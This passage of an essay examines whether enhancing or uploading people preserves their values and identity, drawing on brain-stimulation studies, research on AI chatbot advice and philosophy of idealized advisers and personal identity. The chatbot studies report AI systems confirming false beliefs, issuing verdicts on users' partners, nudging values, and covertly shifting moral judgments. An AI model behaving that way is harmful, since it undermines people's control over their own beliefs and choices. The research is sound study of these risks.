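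*Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble* (Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, 2018) called the claim that deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality "an unchallenged narrative" and reviewed more than 1,535 articles for evidence behind it. A reply, *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018), agreed that the question was important but doubted that the trials Gilbert's group wanted could settle whether stimulation directly causes the changes. Parkinson's disease itself, the drugs for it (which doctors often adjust after the operation) and regaining the use of one's body all alter mood and behaviour. The review *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) listed the lack of randomized trials among the general weaknesses of the research. *Personality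 Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues, 2025) still described the effect on personality as unclear.

*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful recent study. Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, such as kindness, humour, independence or faith in God, and rated how strongly they showed each one. They repeated the ratings six and twelve months after surgery, and a care partner, usually a spouse, rated them separately. Forty-nine pairs completed the study.

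On average, the ratings went up. Twenty-seven patients had at least one change large enough to count as meaningful, and 38 of these 43 changes were increases. Four patients lost some of a trait they had wanted to keep. Care partners reported 37 increases and 5 decreases. Improvement in patients' movement was not significantly associated with how much their character changed.

This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and the patients' average scores rose towards the level they remembered from before the illness. The electrodes may have returned people to how they were before they became ill. An implant that made someone cleverer than they had ever been could not do that, because there would be no earlier period of their life to compare the result with.

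In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation*, patients, caregivers and clinicians gave similar accounts of the patient's personality before the operation. Afterwards, patients reported no significant change, but their families saw more apathy, more disinhibition and worse planning. The families' total score was 11.7 and the patients' was 3.7, with higher scores meaning more trouble.

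The two studies may both be right, since they were about different things. A man can become more affectionate, as he had hoped, and also more reckless without noticing. The second result is a problem for any plan that relies on asking people whether an enhancement has changed their values, because they could honestly answer that they feel the same and be mistaken.

### AI advice in everyday use

AI advice is the only enhancement described so far that is already in use on a huge scale. By late 2025, ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how AI advice affects people by examining 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product.

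The researchers wanted to know when a chatbot leaves someone less in charge of their own life. They describe distortions of reality, value judgment and action, using the example of a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The chatbot might distort reality by convincing the person that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort their value judgment by pressing them to rank jobs above nature when that isn't how they feel. Or it might distort their action by drafting a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

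One AI model first filtered out conversations where no distortion could arise, such as most technical ones. A stronger model then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human raters, more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of the human rating, which is a fairly loose test with only four levels.

The ratings measure a conversation's potential for distortion rather than actual distortion, because a transcript rarely reveals what a person really values. Severe potential for distorting a person's view of reality appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least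 one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

In the value cases, people typically asked the chatbot to judge whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. It did, often calling the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and people rarely disputed its judgments. In some conversations, they also asked what to say next and sent the chatbot's words as their own.

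The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, they found people acting on a false belief the chatbot had confirmed, and in 0.018 per cent they found people regretting something they had done on its advice. They found no case of a distorted value judgment.

That last figure may understate the problem, because the method finds a changed value only if the person notices the change, dislikes it and says so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had really shifted would not regret the change. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point, comparing such cases to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realize it only years later.

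In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of approving ratings than average, as did those in which the user had come to believe something false. Approval was below average only when there were signs of distorted values or actions, often the user's own expressions of regret.

Developers use such preferences to build a preference model, which scores possible answers by how much people would like them, and then train the chatbot to score well. Sharma and colleagues gave one of these models 360 prompts written to tempt a chatbot into making the user's decisions, and had it choose among up to 32 answers to each. Its choices barely changed how common answers that did this were. This training does little to encourage an AI to hand a moral question back to the person who asked it, and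 that person is unlikely to mind getting an answer instead.

### Ten minutes with a neutral adviser

Those figures come from people who sought a verdict. A careful AI would presumably set out the considerations and leave the decision to the person, as a good counsellor does. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether this kind of advice still changes people's values.

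The participants were 200 American adults, who were each given three real dilemmas from an online advice forum, one at a time. In one, a man has been offered a better job in another city, but his partner prefers the city they live in now. Participants wrote advice for each person and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values. They had no help with the first and third dilemmas. On the second, 150 of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text that set out the considerations already in the story. The chatbots had instructions to help people reason and never to recommend anything or promote any value.

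The questionnaire describes people who care about various things and asks, on a scale from 1 to 6, how much each one is like you. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating, so that the scores showed what mattered more to them and what mattered less. They then calculated

personal focus = (4·OC + 3·SE)/7 − (5·CO + 5·ST)/10,

where OC is openness to change, SE is self-enhancement (success and power, rather than enhancement in this report's sense), CO is conservation, meaning tradition and security, and ST is self-transcendence, meaning concern for others. A positive score puts personal interests first.

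All four groups began slightly on the social side. After the conversation, the three chatbot groups had crossed to the personal side. Compared with the group that read the fixed text, they had moved 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.37 to 0.51). The difference had almost disappeared by the end of the next task, which they did without AI.

Nearly all of the change in participants' values was in self-enhancement. They gave more weight to success and status, but their raw ratings of concern for others hardly fell. How much they liked or trusted the chatbot did not predict how far their values shifted. They also borrowed words and ideas from their conversation when they wrote their advice, which resembled that conversation more than someone else's with the same chatbot about the same dilemma.

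Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that extra time spent on the problem might explain part of the shift, since the conversation took about four minutes longer than reading the text. It is also unclear what faded, because the third dilemma was new and nobody later asked participants whether they still stood by their advice on the second.

A change this brief would hardly matter if people lived with their opinions for a while before anyone acted on them, but it would matter if the AI asked for their verdict as soon as the discussion ended. A large group of people might then lean the same way for the same temporary reason, even though the AI had done nothing that looks like persuasion.

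The effects of deliberate persuasion last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people talked for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to shift their moral judgments. Their judgments shifted, and the effect was still there two weeks later. Neutral chats about other topics had no effect. Participants found the two kinds of chatbot about equally likeable and convincing, so they would not have been able to tell from these impressions which one was trying to influence them.

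### Does the ability stay when the AI goes?

To count as an enhancement, AI advice should leave the person better at thinking without it. Otherwise, only the person and the AI together think better, and the person needs the AI's help when giving a verdict.

In the best-known test, published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than students without one, but 17 per cent lower when both groups sat an exam on the same material without it. A second version of the chatbot gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. Its users scored 127 per cent higher in practice, but in the exam they did only about as well as students who had practised without a chatbot.

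Deciding what to value is very different from doing mathematics exercises, and there is much less evidence about how AI affects it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, write that there is almost no systematic research on how repeatedly handing decisions to AI affects people's capacity to deliberate for themselves. They also point out that if the machine supplies the options, the framing and the default, a person who formally approves every decision may no longer be contributing to it.

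The confidence people gain from using AI may last longer than the skill. In another experiment that Rahman and colleagues cite, people's confidence in their own judgment moved towards the confidence an AI adviser expressed, and stayed there when they later made decisions without the adviser. Someone who became more confident this way without becoming more competent would be a worse authority than before, even though they would feel like a better one.

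Losing a skill matters here if a person needs it to see their situation accurately or to tell what they care about. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS, but are no less in charge of their lives. An AI could likewise take over much of a person's arithmetic without weakening their authority, but not much of their moral judgment.

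### From small changes to large ones

None of these studies made people substantially more capable and then checked whether their values had stayed the same. The drug and implant studies measured values or character but didn't test whether people thought better, and the mathematics trial measured only performance. The assumption that people's thinking can be improved without changing their values is therefore still untested, even for the mild enhancements available now.

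A superintelligence might be better than present medicine at avoiding unintended changes to people's values. Serotonin acts across much of the brain, which may explain why a drug for depression also affects how people feel about harming strangers. A more precise drug might not have that effect. In the Parkinson's study, changes in character didn't track improvements in movement, which suggests that an intervention can have its intended effect without necessarily changing a person's character. But the same precision would let an AI adjust someone's values without side effects that might reveal the change.

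Greater intelligence could also change people's values in a way that drugs can't, by leading them to new arguments. Someone with a far better mind might discover many, and drop old commitments for reasons they could explain to anyone able to follow. Citalopram made volunteers less willing to shock strangers without giving them a new argument against it. We therefore can't use experiments on mood and brain chemistry to predict how often new arguments would change someone's values, or in what direction.

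The studies also cover a narrow range of doses and short periods. In the 2015 experiment, citalopram had a larger effect on people who received more relative to their body weight, but the highest dose was only twice the lowest. The longest follow-up in any of these studies was a year. An upload running a thousand times faster than a human would live through a year in under nine hours, so changes that take a lifetime to build up could happen before anyone outside thought to check for them.

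In both Parkinson's studies that compared patients with the people around them, someone who had not had the operation could say whether the patient seemed different. These people sometimes agreed with the patient and sometimes saw problems the patient had missed. If a superintelligence enhanced a whole family or population at once, nobody would be left in a position to notice such changes.

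## Why should a wiser version of a person speak for that person?

Suppose a superintelligence could make someone wiser without changing anything else about them. The wiser person might still disagree with the original, and the AI would need a reason to side with the wiser one. Philosophers face a similar problem in saying what is good for a person. Many think it depends on what the person wants, but people often want things that do them no good. One popular answer appeals to an ideal adviser, an imagined, fully informed version of the person whose advice determines what is good for them.

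### Lonnie's glass of milk

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving an ordinary person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances. The result is A+. We then ask A+ what he would want himself to want if he were in A's position.

Lonnie, for instance, feels miserable while travelling abroad and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated. Lonnie-Plus, the wiser version of him, knows that he is dehydrated, that milk would upset his stomach and worsen his dehydration, and that clear fluids would soon help. If Lonnie-Plus were in Lonnie's place, he would want to want clear fluids, so they are good for Lonnie and milk is not, even though Lonnie would find clear fluids distasteful.

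Railton asks for A+'s advice to A because what A+ wants for himself may not help A. For example, A+ already has all the information, so he doesn't want more, but A may badly need some.

According to Railton, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus recommends them. Lonnie-Plus gives the right advice because he knows those facts. He is therefore less an authority than a source of information, like the patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor. Lonnie can also test the advice. Tad, a traveller in the same condition, drinks clear fluids and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. There is no equally simple test of whether leaving biological life would be good for someone, because an upload who reported feeling better would be judging with a mind that uploading had produced.

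Other philosophers improve the adviser in different ways. David Lewis (1989) required only that a person could imagine the thing in question fully and accurately, without knowing every truth. Michael Smith's adviser, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), is fully rational and has desires that fit together. Smith expected all fully rational people to want the same thing for the same circumstances. Railton doesn't assume that people's interests will agree in this way. If Smith were right, an AI could in principle learn what was best for Lonnie from anybody's improved self.

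### Can one adviser know every life?

Knowing that someone is dehydrated is much easier than comparing the whole lives they might lead. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the approach was unworkable. One of his examples, recalled in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), is the first kiss. To know what each of your possible first kisses would be like, you would have to experience each one without ever having kissed anyone before, and you can do that only once.

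The adviser might live each life in turn, lose all memory of it before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it, and the process might drive the adviser insane. Another difficulty is what Sobel calls the problem of too many voices. Your fully informed self at twenty may give different advice from your fully informed self at sixty, and choosing either seems arbitrary.

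Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that an adviser who could compare every life would have no character of their own. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, contrasts choosing a life with choosing ice cream. Your tastes stay the same whether you choose licorice or peach, but someone choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is choosing which sensibilities to develop. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already the right sort of person for it. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to lack a settled personality that could prefer one to the other. Norlin objects that this shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

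Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, points out that Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never makes mistakes, a standard that hardly any moral theory could meet. If mistakes are allowed, the adviser does not need complete knowledge. A reader gives the example of two people who each live for a single day. One spends it reading a good book and the other spends it being beaten up by angry baboons, and anyone can tell which day is better. Gwern also cites Anton Tupa, who thinks a judge can know what a person's life is like without adopting that person's outlook. If Tupa is right, an adviser could understand why uploads are content without becoming content in the same way.

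These replies show that an adviser could be useful without being perfect. But people don't need an adviser to compare a book with baboons. They would want one for choices like whether to leave biological life, where both options shape the person who judges them and a small error could change the answer.

### A parliament of possible selves

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2012) connects this debate with Yudkowsky's proposal. To extrapolate humanity, an AI may first have to extrapolate individuals, and each extrapolated individual resembles an ideal adviser. Muehlhauser and Williamson think the AI has an easier task than the philosophers, who need a definition of what is good for a person that works in every case. The AI only has to find out what that good is, and it may not need perfect accuracy to produce what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live".

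They suggest a model based on an idea of Bostrom's. The AI simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different ages and along different paths, and lets some of them vote and trade with one another. No version has to live every life, so the amnesia is unnecessary, and versions with conflicting views can each be represented. But no version has the experience to compare all the possible lives. If most of the paths lead to madness, choosing the voters at random could also produce "a vote by the mad".

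One reader wondered why a parliament should settle what is good for one person when people don't accept it as a final answer to their disagreements with each other. Even if it can settle that, someone has to choose its members and voting rules. A parliament with many selves who have lived as uploads will probably view uploading more favorably than one with few.

### Different ways of being informed

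Two advisers can also know the same facts and want different things. David Velleman raised this problem in 1988 against Richard Brandt, another defender of informed desires. The same information can reach a person in words, pictures or diagrams, and each may affect their desires differently. An AI could explain uploading with a table of risks or a film of an upload's day, both accurate. Showing people everything in every form wouldn't solve the problem, because some forms would still be more vivid than others.

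Railton hopes, in a footnote, that complete knowledge would more or less determine A+'s desires, since people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires. But he adds the condition "given a choice of language", and he admits it is a big assumption that the order in which A learns things makes no difference. He warns in another footnote that giving people the knowledge they need to discover their interests may disturb those interests.

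Don Loeb (1995) pointed out that learning enough would take lifetimes and that a person's judgments might keep changing as new information arrived. Limiting the adviser to the science of the person's own day would make what is good for someone depend, implausibly, on when they lived. Gwern replies that a more powerful mind would not have these problems, and that physics allows many kinds of mind that don't follow the laws of human psychology. This may well be true of a superintelligence, but the less an adviser's mind works like a human one, the less obvious it is that the adviser is a version of the person being advised.

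### Better off dead

An adviser who has known far better things may have a low opinion of the ordinary person's life. Sobel compares this to how we might see our own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage. The adviser might conclude that the ordinary person, though perfectly happy, would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that their parliament may not escape this objection.

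Yudkowsky, commenting on their article, suspected that the contempt comes from a known quirk of human judgment. People evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from their present position, and losses hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. This already makes people's choices inconsistent, so an AI building a coherent picture of someone's wishes would have to correct for it. The AI would also give the adviser an accurate model of the original person. The adviser would then stop seeing the original's life as a terrible loss, and would know how much joy an ordinary improvement could bring.

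That deals with contempt caused by a sense of loss. But an adviser might also look down on ordinary life because it contains little of what they now value. Galaxy Joe, Carlsmith's imagined self with a brain the size of a galaxy, could know exactly how much the original Joe enjoys puppies and still think the puppies waste space that could hold patterns of light.

Another reader thought that a perfected self would recommend raising the ordinary person to its own level, rather than death. That advice is a problem for an AI that can carry it out, because an enhanced version of someone may favor enhancing them just because it looks down on the life it has left. Railton tries to avoid this by asking what the idealized person, A+, would want in the place of the ordinary person, A, but he admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his own present desires.

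### Why improve the adviser at all?

David Enoch's 2005 paper "Why Idealize?" challenged the whole approach by comparing it to telling the time. You charge your watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a charged watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to charge the battery. Likewise, improving someone's judgment makes sense if there is an independent truth about what is good for them, but less sense if their desires determine what is good for them.

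Enoch's challenge also applies to deference. If an AI enhances people so that they can get closer to an independent truth, it is treating them as a means of finding that truth, and something better at finding it could replace them. If their judgment itself determines the right answer, the AI has to explain why it can't simply obey them as they are.

In his 2009 reply, Sobel defends informed desires despite his own earlier criticism of them. He says the improvement does track an independent fact, which is what an option would really be like. Someone testing which ice cream you like best might cleanse your palate between flavours and vary the order, to make sure you are responding to the ice cream itself. They can do this without any idea which flavour ought to win. If a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know how badly they would get on, in a sense she doesn't want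 that marriage, only the one she imagines.

Enoch had also argued that philosophers who tie a person's good to that person's desires, so that it won't be alien to the person, should use the person's actual desires. Sobel replies that something can suit a person who doesn't yet desire it, as butter pecan ice cream can suit someone who has never thought of trying it. Enoch was not persuaded and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

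I find Sobel's reply convincing for ice cream and marriage, and it gives an AI a good reason to show people what uploaded life is like before asking whether they want it. But it only justifies giving people a better understanding of their options. Yudkowsky's extrapolation also makes people more like the people they wish they were. This changes how they respond to options they already understand, so it needs a separate justification.

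### Choosing how to improve someone

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith looks for a reason why a wiser version of a person should speak for that person, and doesn't find one. He considers several people whose present attitudes seem mistaken. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a robot with no feelings. Harriet wants her colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child. He also thinks the two cases don't differ in any way that matters. Alfred only needs to learn that the puppy is a robot, but Harriet and Giovanni each have attitudes that conflict, and something has to determine which should give way.

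Human values are tangled up with beliefs and habits, and cognitive enhancement is supposed to turn that tangle into something coherent. Nobody can check whether it preserved the person's values, because on this view their values are whatever the process produces. Checking would be easier with a simple machine, which might have its goals written down in one place. Engineers could make it cleverer and then confirm that the goals were still there.

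Galaxy Joe tells the original Joe that choosing the puppies would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity". The original would agree if he went through the procedure that created galaxy Joe. But a victim of brainwashing also agrees with the brainwasher afterwards, so Carlsmith examines three ways to tell a good procedure from a bad one.

Carlsmith doubts that learning everything the world can teach would give a version of a person any authority to speak for that person. Such full information is the obvious candidate for a procedure that is best regardless of what the person thinks of it. But if you were deciding whether to put down your dog Fido, you probably wouldn't ask a galaxy-sized mind that had once been Fido, and it's unclear why humans are different. People's values also depend on chance. If you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, and move to Delaware with her,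 you may end up reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians. Fully informed versions of you that learned things in different orders might disagree as much as versions of you that did and didn't meet Suzy.

Full information doesn't settle which intuition Giovanni should give up, either. He could try to balance his principles against his intuitions, but he would have to decide how much weight to give each. Scientists favour simple theories partly because the truth is often simple, but that reason doesn't apply to values if there is no independent truth about them.

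The AI could instead improve Joe in whatever way he actually wants to be improved. But Joe may be as undecided about this as about everything else, and his answer might depend on the weather or what he had for breakfast. It is also unclear why his desires about his desires should outrank his other desires. Harriet wants her colleague to suffer and wants to be rid of that desire, but the second want is a desire like the first. People can also be wrong about how they should be improved. Someone may endorse a method of reflection, discover that it would make them give up something they cherish, and reasonably conclude that the method is wrong.

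That suggests asking how Joe would want to be improved if he were wiser. But we would first need to know what kind of wisdom to give him, which was the original question. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system.

### Self-ratification

A change to a person is self-ratifying if the person it produces approves of it. Carlsmith calls self-ratification "too cheap" because so many procedures would pass the test. If he could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips, he could probably do it in a way that left you grateful, believing you had finally seen the light.

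The imagined uploads, nine in ten of whom were glad they had been uploaded, pass the same test, so their gladness is weak evidence. Regret would be stronger evidence. If most of the uploads wished they had stayed biological, even after a change that might have biased them in its favour, the AI would have a strong reason to stop. So an AI can use self-ratification to reject some enhancements, but not to show that an enhancement has produced a better judge.

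Adding more checks doesn't obviously help. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years and taking no step of reasoning unless another ten copies, after a thousand years of their own, would endorse it. He sees no reason not to use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or further copies to check the checkers. In practice, an AI would stop somewhere because it had limited time. But if the procedure is supposed to *define* what is good for Carlsmith, there has to be a reason to stop at one point and not another.

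### Partial agreement may be enough

It may not matter which procedure the AI uses if they all lead to similar conclusions. Carlsmith thinks this is possible, though he doesn't rely on it, and that even partial agreement could be useful. His possible wiser selves may disagree about which incomprehensible thing is best, but hardly any of them will want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks. He can conclude that these would be mistakes for him without knowing which of the selves is right. Any of them might also create a world he would have reason to prefer to the one he would create now, without further reflection.

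I think the best defence of consulting wiser selves is that an AI can treat some conclusions as settled without settling them all, just as we can call some people bald without knowing exactly how many hairs a bald person may have. If wiser selves who had reached their views in very different ways all warned against an irreversible change, that would be good evidence against making it.

The defence is weaker where the selves disagree, and they may well disagree about uploading. Six in ten selves might favour it after one kind of reflection, but only one in ten after another. The AI could average their views, but the result would depend on which kinds of reflection it included and how it weighted them. Agreement would also be weak evidence if the selves had all been improved in similar ways.

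Following the selves who agree can also be risky. Someone with no settled opinion has little to lose by adopting the view those selves share, but someone deeply committed to an embodied human life could lose what they care about most by deferring to a procedure they have no particular reason to trust.

### Who decides to listen?

Carlsmith concludes that the present self still chooses whether to defer. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thought the distress was misplaced, because what the friend would become under certain conditions is just one more fact for him to respond to. He could reject Voldemort, and the parts of himself that would lead there, even if every procedure for improving him made him like Voldemort.

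Carlsmith still wants advice, and he imagines getting it from a civilization of ghostly copies of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time, experiment on themselves, build better minds and report back. He would be strongly inclined to trust the early reports. As the ghosts became stranger, he would find it harder to tell whether they had gone wrong. Deciding to follow them would then be more like making a new choice about who to be than discovering what he had valued all along.

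This protects people from being overruled by their hypothetical selves, but it relies heavily on the judgment of the present self, whose ignorance and confusion were the reason for consulting anyone wiser. Lonnie can reject Lonnie-Plus's advice and drink the milk, but he will still feel worse, and he seems to have made a mistake.

### Must the present person be able to recognise the authority?

An adviser might have authority only if the person could come to recognise it. Rosati thinks that what is good for someone must connect with what they care about, and that advice from a fully informed self can fail to do so. For example, a version of you who understands other people's feelings may want you to stop pointing out your friends' faults. If you lack empathy, this may move you no more than the wishes of an imaginary self who loves chocolate would move someone who hates it. Beaulieu, in *The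 normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the fully informed self by counting people's ideals among their motives, so that a tactless person who would like to be kinder already has some reason to listen.

*Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe, 2023) discusses a medical case in which someone's other self seems to disagree with them. Mr. R. is paralysed from the neck down after falling from a horse, and will need a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days later, with his mental abilities intact, he tells his wife that he wants the ventilator disconnected. But two years earlier he had considered the possibility of such an accident and told her that he would never prefer death. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse his request because he isn't himself.

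Ben-Moshe argues that refusing is easier to justify if Mr. R. could come to accept the other self's authority by reasoning from his current values than if he could accept it only after a blow to the head or some other non-rational conversion. But if Mr. R. has talked it over for a long time and still wants to die, the doctors should stop refusing and concede that this may be what he really wants.

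Lonnie-Plus passes this test, because Lonnie would put down the milk if someone explained dehydration to him. Galaxy Joe fails it. He admits that he can't explain his ideal to the present Joe, so Joe can't reason his way to accepting it. In Yudkowsky's terms, Lonnie-Plus is a short distance from Lonnie, and galaxy Joe is a long distance from Joe.

The test may be too strict. A child can't understand most of an adult's reasons for sending them to school, and the adult may still be right. But being right doesn't mean the adult speaks for the child. Galaxy Joe could likewise be right about the patterns of light without being entitled to give Joe's verdict for him. An AI that acted on galaxy Joe's advice would be relying on his judgment, or on its own judgment that he was wise, rather than on Joe's.

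The harder question is how much help Joe may have. If the AI can enhance him before he considers the matter, he may come to understand galaxy Joe and accept his advice. It could do this gradually and ask for his approval at every step. But if there is no limit to the help, Joe could end up accepting nearly any adviser, because the AI could keep changing him until he agreed. Ben-Moshe's distinction between deliberation and conversion is meant to rule that out, but it's hard to apply when the enhancement alters the mind that does the deliberating. The distinction also assumes that Joe still exists after the enhancement to give his answer.

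## Is an enhanced or uploaded human still the same person?

If Joe doesn't survive the enhancement that produces galaxy Joe, an AI built to defer to Joe has nobody left to defer to. Whether he survives depends on what makes someone the same person over time, and people mean at least three things by "the same person".

DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, distinguishes numerical identity from narrative identity. Numerical identity is being one and the same thing over time, as a car is after a mechanic replaces some of its parts. Narrative identity is someone's understanding of themselves, including their central values, the story they tell about their life, and the people and roles they identify with. An adult who asks "Who am I?" in a midlife crisis is unsure of their narrative identity but still numerically the same person.

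Psychological continuity is the chain of memories, intentions, beliefs and traits that links a person to their earlier self. Many philosophers think numerical identity consists in this chain. DeGrazia instead thinks people are human organisms, which last as long as they are biologically alive, even in a permanent coma.

Enhancement usually changes only narrative identity, which is how a person sees herself. Losing numerical identity would clearly be terrible, because it means ceasing to exist. Confusing the two can make it look as if enhancement is terrible because it changes people's identity. DeGrazia imagines Darian, an academic who wants genetic changes to improve her memory and let her sleep a couple of hours less. Afterwards she may see herself differently, but she will remember her old life and keep most of her plans, so it would be odd to say that she had died and someone else had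 replaced her.

He also sees no good reason to treat traits like intelligence or personality as a core that nobody may alter. Parents try to make their children smarter with games and preschool, and friends applaud a cynical man who tries to become less cynical. He thinks such changes are acceptable if the person freely agrees to them and has a serious reason. He admits that an extreme change of personality might leave friends unsure how to treat the "new" person, but he sets such cases aside as unrealistic, which they would not be with a superintelligence available.

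If people are organisms, a person survives as long as their organism stays alive. Someone whose implant had rewritten all their values would then still be the same person, while an upload who thought exactly as before would not, because the scan had killed the organism. This may be the right account of what people are, but it is a poor way to decide whom the AI should defer to, because the AI needs the person's judgment rather than their living body.

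### How much of a person survives twenty upgrades?

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives the best-known account of psychological continuity. It starts with direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still holding a belief. Connectedness depends on how many of these links hold between a person at two different times. It is strong if the number of links that hold over a day is at least half the number that hold over a day in nearly anyone's life. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Parfit remembers little of any particular day twenty years ago, but he remembers yesterday, and yesterday he remembered the day before, so the chain reaches back through those twenty years.

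Suppose that each upgrade keeps 90 per cent of the links a person still has to their original self. After *n* upgrades, the share that remains is

0.9ⁿ,

which is 53 per cent after six upgrades, 48 per cent after seven and 12 per cent after twenty. Every version of the person is closely linked to the one before it, so the chain never breaks, but the twentieth has lost nearly nine-tenths of what tied it to the original.

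Ordinary ageing also wears these links away, yet we still regard a woman of sixty as the person who left school at eighteen. But pace matters, because Parfit's threshold applies to each day. If an AI spread the twenty upgrades over twenty days, the person would keep enough links each day to survive by this standard. If it made them all in one afternoon, only 12 per cent of the links would last through the day and the chain would break, even if the resulting mind were exactly the same. An AI could therefore meet the standard just by going slowly. It is also unclear what counts as a day for an upload that runs much faster than a human.

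Continuity must also have the right kind of cause. In the narrowest version of Parfit's account, radical and unwanted changes made by tampering with the brain destroy continuity of character, while changes that come from growing older do not. In a wider version, any reliable cause is enough, and in the widest, any cause is. Parfit thinks it matters little which version is right. He compares this to having an artificial eye, which is as good as seeing if it reliably shows someone what is there, even if they do not "see" in the strict sense.

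Parfit also doubts that there is always an answer to whether someone has survived. He imagines surgeons replacing more and more of his cells with ones modelled on those of the actress Greta Garbo. If they replace a few, he wakes up with a new liking for acting, but if they replace them all, the person who wakes up is a copy of Garbo. It is hard to believe that somewhere in between, a few more cells make the difference between life and death. Parfit compares the middle cases to a club that stops meeting before some of its members start another with the same name and rules. Someone could know everything about the meetings and still be unable to say whether it was the same club, because there would be no further fact to settle the question.

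If Parfit is right, even a superintelligence could not discover when an enhanced person stops being the original. It could adopt a convention, such as ending people's authority once they have lost half their psychological links to the original person, but he points out that an arbitrary line can't justify any claim about what matters. Asking the enhanced person wouldn't help either, because "who someone is cannot be shown by who he thinks he is".

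### For and against becoming posthuman

Bostrom defends extreme enhancement in *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). He calls someone posthuman if their health, intellect or emotional life far exceeds what any human could reach today without new technology. He thinks people could become posthuman without ceasing to exist, especially if they changed gradually and kept their memories and goals.

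Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects the radical kind. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that people value much of what they do because they are human, and that these things may mean nothing to a posthuman. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he adds that radical enhancement could cut people off from the memories and commitments that give their lives continuity. A pianist whose implant lets her play anything at sight might still remember twenty years of practice, but those years would no longer explain what she can do or why it matters to her.

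Nobody has yet become posthuman, so the first to do so would have no experienced guide. Children also outgrow what they love, and few adults want their toys back, but children are guided by adults who have already grown up. Agar's concern also affects how far an AI can rely on enhanced people's opinions. If they no longer care about what a biological life contains, they are badly placed to judge what others would lose by giving it up.

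In *Artificial You* (2019), Susan Schneider imagines a shop called the Center for Mind Design, which sells brain enhancements such as chips that give customers extraordinary mathematical ability or the calm of a Zen master. Before buying, a customer would want to know whether they would still be the same person afterward. Many enthusiasts for merging with AI believe that a person is a pattern of information, which could survive in a different material. Schneider objects that enhancement alters the pattern, so some enhancements might end the customer's existence, and the enthusiasts need to say which. Bostrom could follow Parfit and reply that there is no exact limit to how much change a person can survive, but the customer would still have to decide how much enhancement to accept.

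### Uploading a brain slowly or all at once

Uploading raises greater doubts, because the brain may not survive. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes three methods. In destructive uploading, technicians might freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer, and build a computer model from their record of its neurons and connections. In gradual uploading, tiny robots attach to neurons, learn to imitate them, and replace them until no biological neurons remain. Nondestructive uploading records the brain without harming it.

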